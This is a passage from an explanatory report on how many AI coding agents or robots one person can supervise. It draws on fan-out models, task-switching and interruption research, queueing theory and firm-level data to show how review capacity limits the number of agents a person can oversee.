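| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Nearly all the predictions are too low. A designer who had watched people with two robots would have advised against a third, although people did best with at least four. The formula with waiting gives more consistent but less accurate predictions. One reason is that robots in the largest teams spent half their time waiting but still brought out objects that nobody would otherwise have collected. Whether eight robots are too many depends on whether the operator wants the highest total or every robot working properly.

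Crandall and Cummings measured neglect time from the end of one interaction until the robot reached its goal or the operator came back. It more than doubled between the smallest robot teams and the largest, although the robots were identical. Operators with two robots often came back early because they had little else to do, so their short neglect times reflected their own habits as well as the robots' ability.

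### What the operator believes

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work without help and how long its operator thinks it can. In their model, the robot's ability sets an upper limit, called the potential fan-out. The actual fan-out also depends on the operator's estimate, and falls further below the limit as the gap between estimate and ability grows.

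The earlier formula can show why both kinds of misjudgement are harmful. One example is the agent that can run for 24 minutes, needs 6 minutes of attention and does nothing while its supervisor attends to it.

| The supervisor believes it can run for | Agents in rotation | Agents working, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 3 | 2 |
| 24 minutes | 5 | 4 |
| 48 minutes | 9 | 4 |

A supervisor who trusts the agent too little returns after 12 minutes and can handle only three sessions. Too much trust leads the supervisor to return after 48 minutes, which allows nine sessions, but by then each agent has been stuck for 24 minutes. On average only four of the nine are working, the same number as with five sessions and an accurate estimate. The result is worse if the agents continue in the wrong direction instead of stopping, because someone then has to find and undo what they did.

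Perkins and colleagues compared their model with the two most common earlier ones in a study with human operators. Both earlier models overestimated fan-out, as the researchers had expected, and the new one was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports a second study in a different test setting, with uncertainty from the environment, the robots' behaviour and the way people interacted with them. The new model was again more accurate. Once the researchers corrected for measurement error, it also had a fixed upper limit, which the older formulas lack.

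Perkins found that the older models predict too many robots, which seems to contradict Crandall and Cummings's finding that they mostly predicted too few. Much of the difference may come from how researchers measure neglect time. Olsen and Wood timed robots without an operator and overestimated neglect time, since real operators intervened early. Crandall and Cummings underestimated it because the operators in their study often came back to robots before they had to. The two researchers also judged fan-out by the team's total score, which counts the work of robots that spend much of their time waiting. An old formula can therefore predict too many or too few robots, depending on the measurements used. Separating the robot's ability from the operator's estimate of it is a sensible remedy.

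In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) draws on three experiments to conclude that the match between the robots' capability and the operator's attention matters more than autonomy alone. A more capable robot is little help to an operator who keeps checking it as often as the old one. People who supervise AI agents face the same difficulty each time a new model comes out, because their experience with the previous model is no longer a reliable guide to how long they can leave the new one alone.

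Perkins also extended the model to operators who command robots in groups. One instruction can then set many robots to work, so teams can be much larger, but the operator sees less of what each robot is doing and has less control over it. Similarly, a supervisor who talks to one agent that directs ten others has only one conversation to follow but knows less about each agent's work.

All three experiments come from the same line of research on robot teams. They are the best evidence so far that an operator's judgement affects fan-out, but they don't measure how well people judge the abilities of AI agents.

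### From three people per robot to sixteen robots per person

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010) report in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* that the ratio of operators to robots in practice ranges from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. *Teams*, part of an online survey of human–robot interaction, reports that search and rescue robots typically need two or more people each. One may drive while another studies the camera images.

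In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed studies of people controlling several vehicles and attributed much of this range to differences in what the operator has to do. The most basic task is keeping the vehicle moving safely. Navigation is the next level up, and the highest is the mission itself, such as choosing targets and interpreting sensor data. An operator who has to fly a drone by hand has little attention left for anything else.

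The highest figures came from systems that left the operator only mission decisions. In one experiment, people could control up to 12 Tomahawk missiles that flew and navigated by themselves. Another study proposed that one person could direct eight flying munitions, but it assumed that the munitions would find targets and divide up the work themselves, which no system in use could yet do. The estimate for combat drones on missions against air defences was about five. According to the review, such figures are hard to compare because the studies define control differently and automate to different degrees.

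Some of the figures also hide weak supervision. One team tested combat drones that proposed plans for an operator to accept or reject, and settled on a limit of four per operator. The proposals were usually right, and operators got used to accepting them. With more automation, operators destroyed more things that were not targets. An operator in such a test could appear to be managing all the drones while no longer deciding much.

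Whetten and colleagues question whether operators should handle as many machines as possible. They had people search for bombs with six simulated robots, either alone or in pairs. Those working alone kept 3.47 robots active on average, and those in pairs 2.19 each. In a harder version with 14 robots, people in pairs also had a lower fan-out, but they answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental effort than those working alone. The study shows that an operator with fewer machines may have attention left for other parts of the job, which fan-out doesn't measure. It doesn't prove that everyone should run fewer, because the task itself limited how many robots a pair could use.

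### Does the formula fit AI agents?

The basic ratio also applies well to coding agents. An operator can supervise more agents if each one runs longer without help or takes less time to correct. But some of the formula's assumptions are a poor fit for coding sessions.

Neglect time varies widely from one task to the next. Turns in Claude Code, for example, range from under a minute to more than 45 minutes. Averaging neglect time hides how this variation affects the supervisor. If half of an agent's runs last 4 minutes and half last 44, the average is 24 minutes, and the formula still gives a fan-out of 5. But the supervisor gets more requests than they can answer in time whenever several short runs coincide, and has nothing to do whenever several long runs coincide. They rarely know in advance how long a run will last, so they can't plan around this variation the way a drone operator plans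 around a flight schedule.

It is also difficult to tell when the neglect time has ended, because by definition it ends when performance falls below an acceptable level, which may be long before the agent stops or asks a question. Olsen and Goodrich noticed this problem even with their simple robot, which could appear effective because it was moving quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end. The people in their experiments could at least see the dead end on a map. An agent that misunderstood its task after 5 minutes may edit files and run tests for another 35 without anything looking wrong on the supervisor's screen, and a log would then record a neglect time of 40 minutes instead of 5.

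Unnoticed problems like this caused most of the waiting in the drone experiment, and they are likely to be harder to spot in code. A supervisor can find them only by checking the work before the agent reports that it has finished. Checking takes attention even when nothing is wrong, but the formula counts only the attention that a robot needs.

The tasks also affect one another. A supervisor with three sessions has three pairs that might conflict, while one with six sessions has 15. According to *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, the demands that independent robots place on a person grow in proportion to their number, but when robots must coordinate closely under a person's direction, the difficulty of managing them grows faster than their number. Developers avoid much of this difficulty by giving each agent separate files, but that limits how many agents they can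 use. Olsen and Wood saw a similar limit in their mazes, where robots that all started in one corner got in each other's way. They called it task saturation, meaning that more robots wouldn't help with the task even if the operator could handle them.

Finally, the formula leaves out the review of finished work. In the maze experiments, a robot succeeded by touching its target, so nobody had to check the result. Suppose an agent works on a task for two stretches of 24 minutes and needs 6 minutes of attention after each. Its fan-out is 48/12 + 1 = 5. If the finished change then takes 20 minutes to check properly, the supervisor spends 32 minutes on the task instead of 12, and fan-out falls by half, to 48/32 + 1 = 2.5.

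A supervisor can still keep more than two or three such agents running for a while, because finished code can wait in a review queue while its agent starts another task, whereas a robot that needs help stands idle until someone comes. The number of open sessions can therefore keep rising after the supervisor has run out of time to review their output.

### Longer runs and longer reviews

AI agents can now work alone for hours, and the original formula suggests that this should greatly increase the number one person can supervise. With 6 minutes of attention per run, an agent that works alone for 8 hours would have a fan-out of 81. But a longer run usually produces more to check. If review time is a fixed share r of the time the agent runs, the formula becomes:

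FO = NT / (IT + r × NT) + 1

Suppose that each minute of running adds 15 seconds of review, so that r is 0.25.

| The agent runs alone for | Fan-out without review | Fan-out with review |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 5 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 11 | 3.9 |
| 4 hours | 41 | 4.6 |
| 8 hours | 81 | 4.8 |

As runs get longer, the fixed 6 minutes spent starting and helping each agent matter less, and fan-out approaches 1/r + 1, which is 5 in this case. A supervisor who checks all the agents' work at this rate can therefore never supervise more than five, however long they run. Most of the benefit of longer runs comes within the first few hours.

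Review time may also grow faster than run time. Someone who checks a large change has to consider how its parts affect one another, so a change twice as large can take more than twice as long to check. If a 24-minute run takes 6 minutes to review, and each doubling of the run quadruples the review time, fan-out falls from 3 to 2.6 for a 48-minute run and 1.9 for a 96-minute run. Once runs exceed a certain length, greater autonomy would then reduce the number of agents one person can properly supervise.

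This ceiling doesn't apply to some tasks, because their results stay short. The agent that investigated an alarm for the Kiro team left the engineer only a brief to read. The brief might have been no longer if the agent had searched ten times as many logs. Review time for such work hardly grows with the length of the run, so the large numbers in the middle column become more realistic, as long as the engineer can judge the answer without repeating the search.

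For other tasks, the supervisor can raise the limit only by spending less time on review for each minute that an agent runs. Cutting review time from 15 seconds to 3 raises the limit from 5 agents to 21. The formula gives 21 whether the supervisor has found a faster way to check the work or has stopped reading most of it.

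## What does switching between agent sessions cost?

The robotics formulas include switching between machines in interaction time, so they don't show how long switching takes. If a supervisor spends six minutes on an agent, working out what it has been doing could take one of those minutes or four. Better habits could save some of that time without reducing how much the supervisor checks.

People use "switching cost" for several different effects. A person who changes from one set of rules to another is briefly slower. A person who returns to an unfinished task needs time to remember where it stood. A person who has just left a task may still be thinking about it while working on the next one. Psychologists have studied these effects separately, and the delays they measured are much shorter than popular accounts suggest.

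### Changing from one rule to another

In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, Rogers and Monsell (1995) showed people pairs of characters and asked them to say either whether the digit was odd or even, or whether the letter was a consonant or a vowel. In most of the experiments, people changed tasks on every second trial. They were slower after each change, even though they always knew which task was next.

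The delay shrank when people had up to 0.6 seconds to prepare for the next pair. A large part of it remained even with 1.2 seconds, but only on the first trial of the new task. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can partly prepare for a new task in advance, but can't finish switching until they see the material. The delay was also longer when the pair contained a character that belonged to the other task.

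Switching delays in experiments of this kind last a fraction of a second. In an hour, a supervisor who changed sessions 12 times would lose a few seconds to them, too little to explain why people find five sessions exhausting.

People repeat a task more slowly when they know they might have to do a different one next. LaPlume et al. (2022) note that this slowdown, called the mixing cost, tends to be larger than the slowdown from the switch itself. They attribute the mixing cost to the extra load on working memory and to staying ready for a change. A supervisor with three open sessions may therefore work a little more slowly even while staying with one of them, though an effect on split-second reactions may not carry over to reading code.

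### Finding the place again

The resumption lag is the time between returning to an interrupted task and doing the first useful thing on it. The leading explanation comes from Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*. They argue that people store an intention, such as "check the date format next", in ordinary memory, where it fades like anything else. Each memory has a level of activation, and the most active one directs what the person does. A simplified version of their equation is:

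activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is how often the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the number of seconds since they formed it. If someone concentrates on a goal for 2 seconds and brings it to mind 20 times, the rate Altmann and Trafton's model assumes, its activation is ln(20/√2), or 2.65. After 20 seconds on something else it falls to 1.45, and after another 20 seconds to 1.13. Most of the fading happens early, while newer goals from the interrupting task are still fresh and more likely to come to mind. Altmann and Trafton conclude that a person can recover the old goal only with a cue that is present both when they leave the task and when they return.

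*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested the prediction about fading. Students programmed a simulated video recorder and had to break off every few seconds to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. When they came back, their first click took 1,548 milliseconds on average, about 0.6 seconds longer than the 949 milliseconds between clicks in uninterrupted work.

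A second experiment used interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. On the curve that Monk and colleagues fitted to the results, the time people took to resume rises from about 1.2 seconds after the shortest interruption to 1.8 after the longest, and most of the rise comes within the first 15 to 25 seconds of interruption. Students resumed with the wrong step 2% of the time after a 3-second interruption and 10% of the time after 38 or 58 seconds. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, found that people solving a puzzle took longer to resume after a more complex interruption.

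These results apply poorly to a supervisor who has been away from a session for 45 minutes. Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions about interruptions longer than one minute. Extending their curve to 45 minutes gives a resumption lag of about 2.5 seconds, far too short for anyone returning to a half-finished change in a large program. The students only had to remember which button came next, and the recorder was as they had left it. An agent keeps working while its supervisor is away, so the supervisor has to remember what they wanted and find out what has happened since. The second part probably takes most of the time.

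### Attention that stays on the last task

The management researcher Sophie Leroy uses the term "attention residue" for thoughts about one task that persist while a person works on another. Leroy's *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (2009) reports two experiments in which people struggled to shift their attention from an unfinished task and then did worse on the next one.

*The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (Jarrett, 2009) describes the first experiment, in which 84 students worked on a word puzzle that was either solvable or impossible, and half of them believed they had little time. They then judged whether strings of letters were real words. Some of the words came from the puzzle, and a student who recognised those especially quickly was probably still thinking about it. Students who had finished the puzzle under time pressure showed the least residue.

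In the second experiment, with 78 students, those who had finished under time pressure also did better at judging job applicants' CVs. Those who had finished without time pressure did not get this benefit. Leroy's explanation is that finishing under time pressure gives people a stronger sense that the task is closed.

Leroy measured residue through word recognition and the quality of decisions, so it can't be expressed in minutes. Comparing CVs resembles reviewing code much more than following an aeroplane symbol does, because it also involves reading detailed material and reaching a judgement. A supervisor who sends one agent back to work and then reviews another's changes has left the first task unfinished. If residue affects supervisors as it affected the students, they will review less well without taking any longer. This may make residue more worrying than a delay, because a record of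 their working time won't show it. However, handing a task back to an agent may feel more like finishing it than abandoning a puzzle does, and the experiments can't show whether that's so.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

Gloria Mark, who studies office work at the University of California, Irvine, said in a 2006 interview with Gallup that people took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to interrupted work, counting only work they resumed the same day. In between, they typically worked on about two other things. Productivity articles often cite the 23 minutes as the time it takes to refocus after an interruption, but it is the time people spent away from the task. A 2005 paper by Mark, Victor González and Justin Harris gives a similar average of about 25 minutes.

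People therefore spent most of the 23 minutes on other work, and the figure doesn't show how long they took to regain concentration after returning. A supervisor who leaves one session, deals with two others and returns after 23 minutes has lost only the time spent getting back into each session.

Another result from the same line of research shows that the popular reading can't be true as a general rule. Monk and colleagues cite a 2004 study by González and Mark in which office workers changed tasks every three minutes on average. If the workers had lost even three minutes of concentration with each change, they would have got nothing done. The average loss must have been well below that, although many of the changes were probably minor.

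Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft recorded what 27 of the company's employees did on their computers over two weeks, and published the results in 2007. After an email or message alert, people spent nearly 10 minutes on the interruption and then another 10 to 15 before they returned to focused work on the original task. These figures measure time away more than difficulty in concentrating, since people often went on to look at other things after an alert interrupted them, but they do show that a brief interruption can lead to a long absence.

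The study closest to supervising coding agents is Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber's from 2011, which analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmers started editing within a minute of resuming work in only about a tenth of the sessions, and edited without first looking at other parts of the program in only 7%. Programmers evidently need minutes to get back into code. But some of that time is useful, because a programmer who rereads a function before changing it is also checking it. A supervisor may need less time than these programmers to answer a simple question, and more to judge a change written by someone else.

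### What people who run agents report

Long and colleagues surveyed 16 developers before a trial of their planning and monitoring tool. Fourteen said switching between sessions was mentally taxing, 11 had trouble recalling what they had already done, and 15 struggled to reconstruct the decisions their agents had made. One developer in the earlier interviews concentrated on one window and then "couldn't remember or even find" the instructions given in another.

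In the trial, each developer worked on one small project with the tool and one without it, for up to 20 minutes each. They rated their agreement that switching sessions disrupted their focus at an average of 4.50 out of 7 without the tool and 2.69 with it. They also completed 63% more tickets per minute with the tool. The ticket counts come from logs and recordings, but the ratings are self-reported. The faster work can't be attributed to easier switching alone, because the tool also helped developers plan. The tasks involved no code review, and 15 of the 16 developers described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel.

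Osmani (2026) estimates in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that people need "minutes" to reload an agent's context and never reload it perfectly. Osmani describes five agents as five such reloads plus a constant background worry about which one to check. The figure is an experienced engineer's estimate, not a measurement. It fits Parnin and Rugaber's findings and is several hundred times longer than the delay in the video recorder experiment.

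### Twelve switches an hour

A supervisor who visits each of five sessions every 25 minutes switches 12 times an hour. How much this affects the working day depends almost entirely on whether a switch takes seconds or minutes.

| Cost of each switch | Lost per hour | Left for the work itself | Left per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 7 seconds | almost 60 minutes | almost 5 minutes |
| 1 minute | 12 minutes | 48 minutes | 4 minutes |
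| 2 minutes | 24 minutes | 36 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 48 minutes | 12 minutes | 1 minute |

Suppose each visit needs three minutes of reading and deciding. If each switch takes two minutes, the supervisor can barely manage all five sessions. If it takes one minute, there is time for a sixth. If it takes four, each switch and visit together take seven minutes, so the supervisor can make fewer than nine visits an hour, enough for three sessions but not four.

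A supervisor who keeps five sessions going anyway has one minute per visit to do three minutes' work. They can't choose to switch faster, because they have to know what the agent was doing before they can answer it, but they can spend less time reading. Slow switching can therefore make their checking less thorough even when the agents produce no more than before.

### Operators who are told where to look

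If choosing which session to visit takes attention, a computer could choose instead. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that searched an office building for victims. The robots followed planned routes on their own, but sometimes one got into trouble and the operator had to steer it to the next point on its route. Operators also had to spot victims in the robots' camera images and mark them on a map.

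Models based on neglect time treat the operator's attention as a number of minutes per robot. Under these models, performance should be the same whether the operator or a computer chooses the next robot, as long as the order is equally good. In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots under three arrangements: no alarms, a panel showing every robot in trouble, or a single alarm at a time in order of arrival. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the two alarm systems should have worked equally well.

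Operators who could see all the alarms took a combined 933 seconds to reach failing robots, compared with 1,120 for those who saw one alarm at a time and 1,210 for those who had no alarms. Only the difference between seeing all the alarms and having none was statistically reliable. Operators who saw all the alarms were also reliably quicker than both other groups to select a robot that had a victim in view, but all three groups found about the same number of victims.

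The second experiment gave 30 people eight robots with failures of varying difficulty. One version of the display always sent operators to the robot that was quickest to repair. This order lets a person complete the most repairs in a given time, so it should have beaten the operators' own choices.

| Who chose the next robot | Failures fixed | Victims missed | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 17.8 | 15 | 1.13 |
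| The computer, quickest repair first | 17.0 | 13 | 1.2 |
| The computer, in order of arrival | 15.7 | 11 | 2.0 |

The expected advantage in repairs didn't appear. Operators who chose which failures to fix repaired about as many as those who followed the best possible order, and more than those who took failures as they came, but they also missed the most victims and reported more frustration. Lewis and colleagues suggest that watching and choosing among the robots left these operators less attention for the camera pictures.

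One possible explanation is that switching is harder when the person hasn't chosen to switch. Someone who picks the next robot has already looked at it and can begin to prepare, while someone who is sent to it can't prepare and may have to find it on the map first. Another is that the computer's order conflicted with what operators wanted to do, so they followed it half-heartedly. Lewis and colleagues suggest both explanations but tested neither. The single alarm also told operators little about the other robots, so the results may be due as much to missing information as to lack of choice.

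### What makes a switch cheaper

People who can choose when to respond to an interruption usually finish a small part of their work first. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, studied what people gain from even a brief delay. Seventeen staff at a US naval laboratory planned simulated tank missions and were interrupted 10 times in each of three 20-minute sessions. Some got an 8-second warning before each interruption, and the others got none. Those who were warned often used the time to tell themselves what to do next, such as adjusting a tank's load when they returned.

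In the first session, the warning helped people resume about 4 seconds faster. By the third session, people without the warning had learned to resume just as quickly. The 8-second pause took longer than the time it saved, though Trafton and colleagues think that 1 or 2 seconds would work equally well. An agent's question rarely needs an answer within seconds, so a supervisor can usually finish reading a function before turning to it.

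A written note serves the same purpose for longer absences. In Leroy and Glomb's *Tasks Interrupted* (2018), people wrote down where they had stopped and what remained to be done before moving to another task, which takes about a minute according to the University of Washington's *Task interrupted* (2018). In two experiments with 66 and 44 students, those who wrote the note remembered more of the CVs they read next and made better decisions about them. The studies didn't test whether the note also helped people when they returned to the first task, although Leroy expects it would.

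At a minute each, 12 such notes an hour would take up a fifth of a supervisor's time, so they make sense before a difficult review but not before every short answer. Half of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed kept text files of decisions and results, which they could also give to the agent in its next session. A supervisor's own note only records how things stood when they left, and the agent's window will nearly always have changed by the time they return. In another set of puzzle experiments, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people resumed more slowly if the visual cues they had relied on had changed during the interruption.

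Similarity between tasks can make switching easier or harder. Lewis and colleagues suggest that operators who repaired the quickest failures first may have benefited from doing several of the same kind in a row. Osmani similarly advises letting agents' finished work collect and reviewing four results in one sitting, because it takes more effort to recover the context for each one separately. But in Rogers and Monsell's experiments, people were slower when the material also reminded them of the other task. Two sessions that look alike but follow different rules could slow a supervisor in the same way, for example if both change payment code but only one is allowed to alter the database. Reviewing similar changes together should help most when the supervisor can apply the same standard to all of them.

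## What happens when agents finish work faster than it can be reviewed?

Reviewing finished work in batches saves some switching, but only if the supervisor clears each batch at least as fast as the agents add new work. Queueing theory predicts how long work waits to be reviewed. It treats the reviewer as a server, like the only cashier in a shop.

### One reviewer and a queue

The arrival rate (λ) is the number of finished items that reach the reviewer per hour. The review time (S) is how long one proper check takes on average. Multiplying the two gives utilisation (ρ), the share of the reviewer's available time taken up by arriving work:

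ρ = λ × S

If a review takes 6 minutes, or a tenth of an hour, 8 items an hour give a utilisation of 0.8. As long as utilisation stays below 1, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review (T) is:

T = S / (1 − ρ)

At 8 items an hour, T is 6/0.2, or 30 minutes. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, then gives the average number of items waiting or under review (N):

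N = λ × T

| Items per hour | Utilisation | Average time to completion | Items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 15 minutes | 1.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 120 minutes | 19 |

When agents go from finishing 6 items an hour to 8, the average wait for review grows by 15 minutes, but going from 9 to 9.5 adds an hour. At 10 an hour or more, there is no stable average because the queue grows without end.

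Because agents finish at uneven intervals, work has to wait even when the reviewer has time to spare overall. If three agents finish together, two of the results wait, even if the reviewer was idle for the previous fifteen minutes. The busier the reviewer is, the fewer gaps there are for catching up.

Little's law holds for almost any queue that isn't growing. If a team has 40 open changes and completes 10 an hour, each change stays open for four hours on average, regardless of the order the team works in. The waiting formula applies to fewer queues because it also assumes that there is one reviewer, items arrive randomly and independently, nothing leaves the queue unreviewed, and many reviews are short while a few are long.

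Coding agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. Their supervisor often starts several at once, so they tend to finish in clusters, which makes waits longer. Waits also depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, the average time to completion at 8 items an hour would fall from 30 minutes to 18. If nine reviews in ten took 2 minutes and the tenth took 42, the average review would still take 6 minutes, but the average time to completion would rise to 66. A few large changes can therefore hold up all the small ones behind them.

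The results are also long-run averages. At 9.5 items an hour, the average delay would take weeks of working time to approach two hours, so someone who starts each morning with an empty queue never sees a delay that long.

### A longer queue or a shorter look

If the agents finish 12 items an hour and a reviewer spends 6 minutes on each, the reviewer completes 10 an hour and the queue grows by 2. After eight hours, 16 items are left, which would take another 96 minutes to review. To keep up with all 12, the reviewer would have to spend only 5 minutes on each.

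If agents produce twelve items an hour and each takes an average of six minutes to check, every hour of output needs 72 minutes of review. Either the backlog grows by 12 minutes of work each hour or the reviewer shortens the reviews, unless the reviewer approves some items unread or the agents produce less.

The pressure to cut reviews short begins before work arrives faster than a reviewer can check it. To keep the average time to completion at 30 minutes, including waiting, a reviewer can spend 6 minutes on each item when 8 arrive per hour, but only about 5.5 minutes when 9 arrive and 4.3 when 12 do. A supervisor who dislikes keeping agents or colleagues waiting may therefore start checking less while there is still enough time, in theory, to check everything properly.

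Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as a condition for meaningful human review:

V × L ≤ C

Reviewers can keep up only if utilisation, (V × L)/C, does not exceed 1, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When utilisation exceeds 1, Naito calls C/(V × L) the coverage ratio. In the example it is 60/72, or 83%. Either some outputs then go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and either way the reviewer catches a smaller share of the errors.

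An organisation may not notice that more errors are getting through, because it learns only about the ones it catches. Suppose one item in ten contains an error, and a 6-minute review catches 80% of them. At 10 items an hour, the reviewer catches 0.8 errors an hour and misses 0.2. If the load rises to 12 items an hour, the reviewer has only 5 minutes for each. If the share caught then falls to 70%, the reviewer catches 0.84 errors an hour and misses 0.36. Missed errors have risen by 80%, while the number caught has hardly changed. The 70% is invented for the example, and how hurried reviewers actually decide is an empirical question.

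Naito also finds that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity, the load always overtakes capacity eventually. Adding capacity delays this surprisingly little. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the limit by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years, and slowing the growth is much more effective than either measure.

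*Flow-by-Flow* is a theoretical paper about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit work and no mechanical test can establish whether it is right. In software, by contrast, automated tests catch some faults, and a supervisor can start fewer agents. The condition still applies to any work that needs a person, but when it is broken, the supervisor or their manager has usually chosen to break it.

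### Agents that wait their turn

The review queue can grow without limit only if agents keep starting new tasks while their old work is waiting. If each agent stops until someone has reviewed its last change, the queue can't hold more items than there are agents. The table below shows what happens when agents run for 24 minutes on average and then need a 6-minute review, assuming both times vary as widely as in the waiting formula.

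| Agents | Changes reviewed per hour | Agents working, on average | Time from finishing to the end of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 9 minutes |
| 5 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13 minutes |
| 10 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 36 minutes |
| 20 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 96 minutes |

For these times, the basic fan-out formula gives five agents, which would keep the supervisor busy every minute. When the times vary realistically, five agents keep the supervisor busy only 80% of the time, because sometimes all five are running and at other times several stop at once. A few more agents fill the supervisor's free time. Beyond about ten, each additional agent adds almost nothing but another idle session.

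With 20 agents, 16 (80%) are idle or under review at any moment. Agents at Anthropic also spend 80% of session time waiting for a person. The match is partly luck, since nights and meetings may account for much of Anthropic's figure, but the example shows that agents can be idle most of the time even when their supervisor never stops working.

A supervisor doesn't have to let unreviewed work pile up. If each agent waits until someone has checked its last task, the review queue can't grow longer than the number of agents. But idle agents look wasteful, so supervisors may give them new tasks before that check, which removes the limit on the queue.

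### Why a second step limits the first

Amdahl's law describes the same ceiling from another direction. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. If p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of processors, the speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a change needs 60 minutes of writing and 20 minutes of review by one person, writing makes up three-quarters of the total, so p is 0.75. With three agents dividing the writing perfectly, the change would take 40 minutes instead of 80, a speed-up of 2. Six agents would give a speed-up of 2.7. Any number of agents would give less than 4, because the 20 minutes of review remain.

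With several changes in progress, the developer can review one while agents write others. Output then reaches the limit set by review time sooner, but the limit stays the same. Three agents that each finish one change an hour produce enough work to fill the developer's hour with reviews. That yields three changes an hour, again four times the 0.75 that a developer completes alone. In practice the developer would get slightly less, because reviews would fill the whole hour only if each change arrived exactly when the last review ended.

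The greatest possible gain is smaller if agents' work is harder to check. It drops from 4 to 2.7 if review takes 30 minutes instead of 20. A team that buys faster agents could therefore improve less than it expected, even if writing took no time.

### Leaving the supervisor some slack

The queue formula suggests that a reviewer should not be busy all the time. A simulation by Whetten and colleagues supports this for a different reason. In their model, a robot's performance rises steadily while an operator attends to it and falls steadily while the operator is away. Each robot needs attention a tenth of the time, so one fully occupied operator can keep ten robots above the minimum performance.

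A fully occupied operator reaches each robot just as its performance falls to the required minimum. An operator with fewer robots can return sooner and raise performance higher than necessary. The team's total performance was greatest when operators had half their capacity free, so five robots achieved more than ten. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% for communication.

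The second comparison uses twice as many people, so it doesn't show that spare capacity is cheaper. The first is more interesting, but it depends heavily on the numbers in the model. In the paper's equations, a fully loaded operator leaves each robot at only a tenth of its maximum performance, so an operator with free time has a lot of room to improve it. The simulation also leaves out errors and losses from switching between robots. Whetten and colleagues warn that the best amount of slack depends on such assumptions.

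Free time to check on coding agents early would help a supervisor if those checks often caught an agent heading in the wrong direction, but it would help much less if the agents rarely went wrong.

### What happened to review times

Before agents, reviewers kept up because reading code took less time than writing it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) calls this a happy accident. In queueing terms, reviewers' utilisation was low enough that nobody had to think about it.

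*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence on what changed. It compares firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendars. Coding speed rose more than output did. For agents, Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to a bottleneck in code review.

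Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, gives the estimates for firms that adopted agents:

| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Average review time | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Pull requests sent back for changes | from 13% to 25% |
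| People doing reviews, as a share of workers | +14% |
| Size of pull requests | no significant change |
| Completed tasks in the firms' planning software | no significant change |

If review time here means how long a pull request stays under review, then by Little's law, 23% more pull requests that each take 49% longer would leave about 83% more under review at any moment.

The extra pull requests alone can't easily explain the delay, since the number of reviewers grew too. But a pull request sent back for changes rejoins the queue. If each of these returns once, reviewers face 36% more reviews, or about 19% more per reviewer. A reviewer who was already fairly busy would fall well behind.

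If this explanation is right, the quality of the agents' work matters as much as the amount, and Pipeline Mag interprets the results that way. Stricter review rules are a good alternative explanation, because they would also produce more requests for changes and longer delays, even if the code were no worse. A junior engineer interviewed for the study said that after AI-generated code caused outages, new rules required senior approval for it.

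The same engineer's project had only one person who could approve changes, and that person looked at the work about once a week. Even if no other changes were waiting, a change submitted at a random time would wait three and a half days on average. Long review times therefore don't prove that reviewers have too much to review. Reviewers may have other duties, or a firm may let too few people approve changes.

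Reviewers at these firms sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests, so they don't seem to have responded to the load by approving work more readily. The rise in comments is weaker evidence of careful reading, because AI tools were writing 23.3% of review comments by March 2026. If the 35% rise includes those comments, and AI tools wrote none before, people's comments per pull request rose by only about 4%.

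Chen and Stratton have since extended their records. According to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), the November version covers 655 firms and 445 million events up to August 2026, so it includes more of the period when agents became capable of long tasks.

### Longer waits elsewhere

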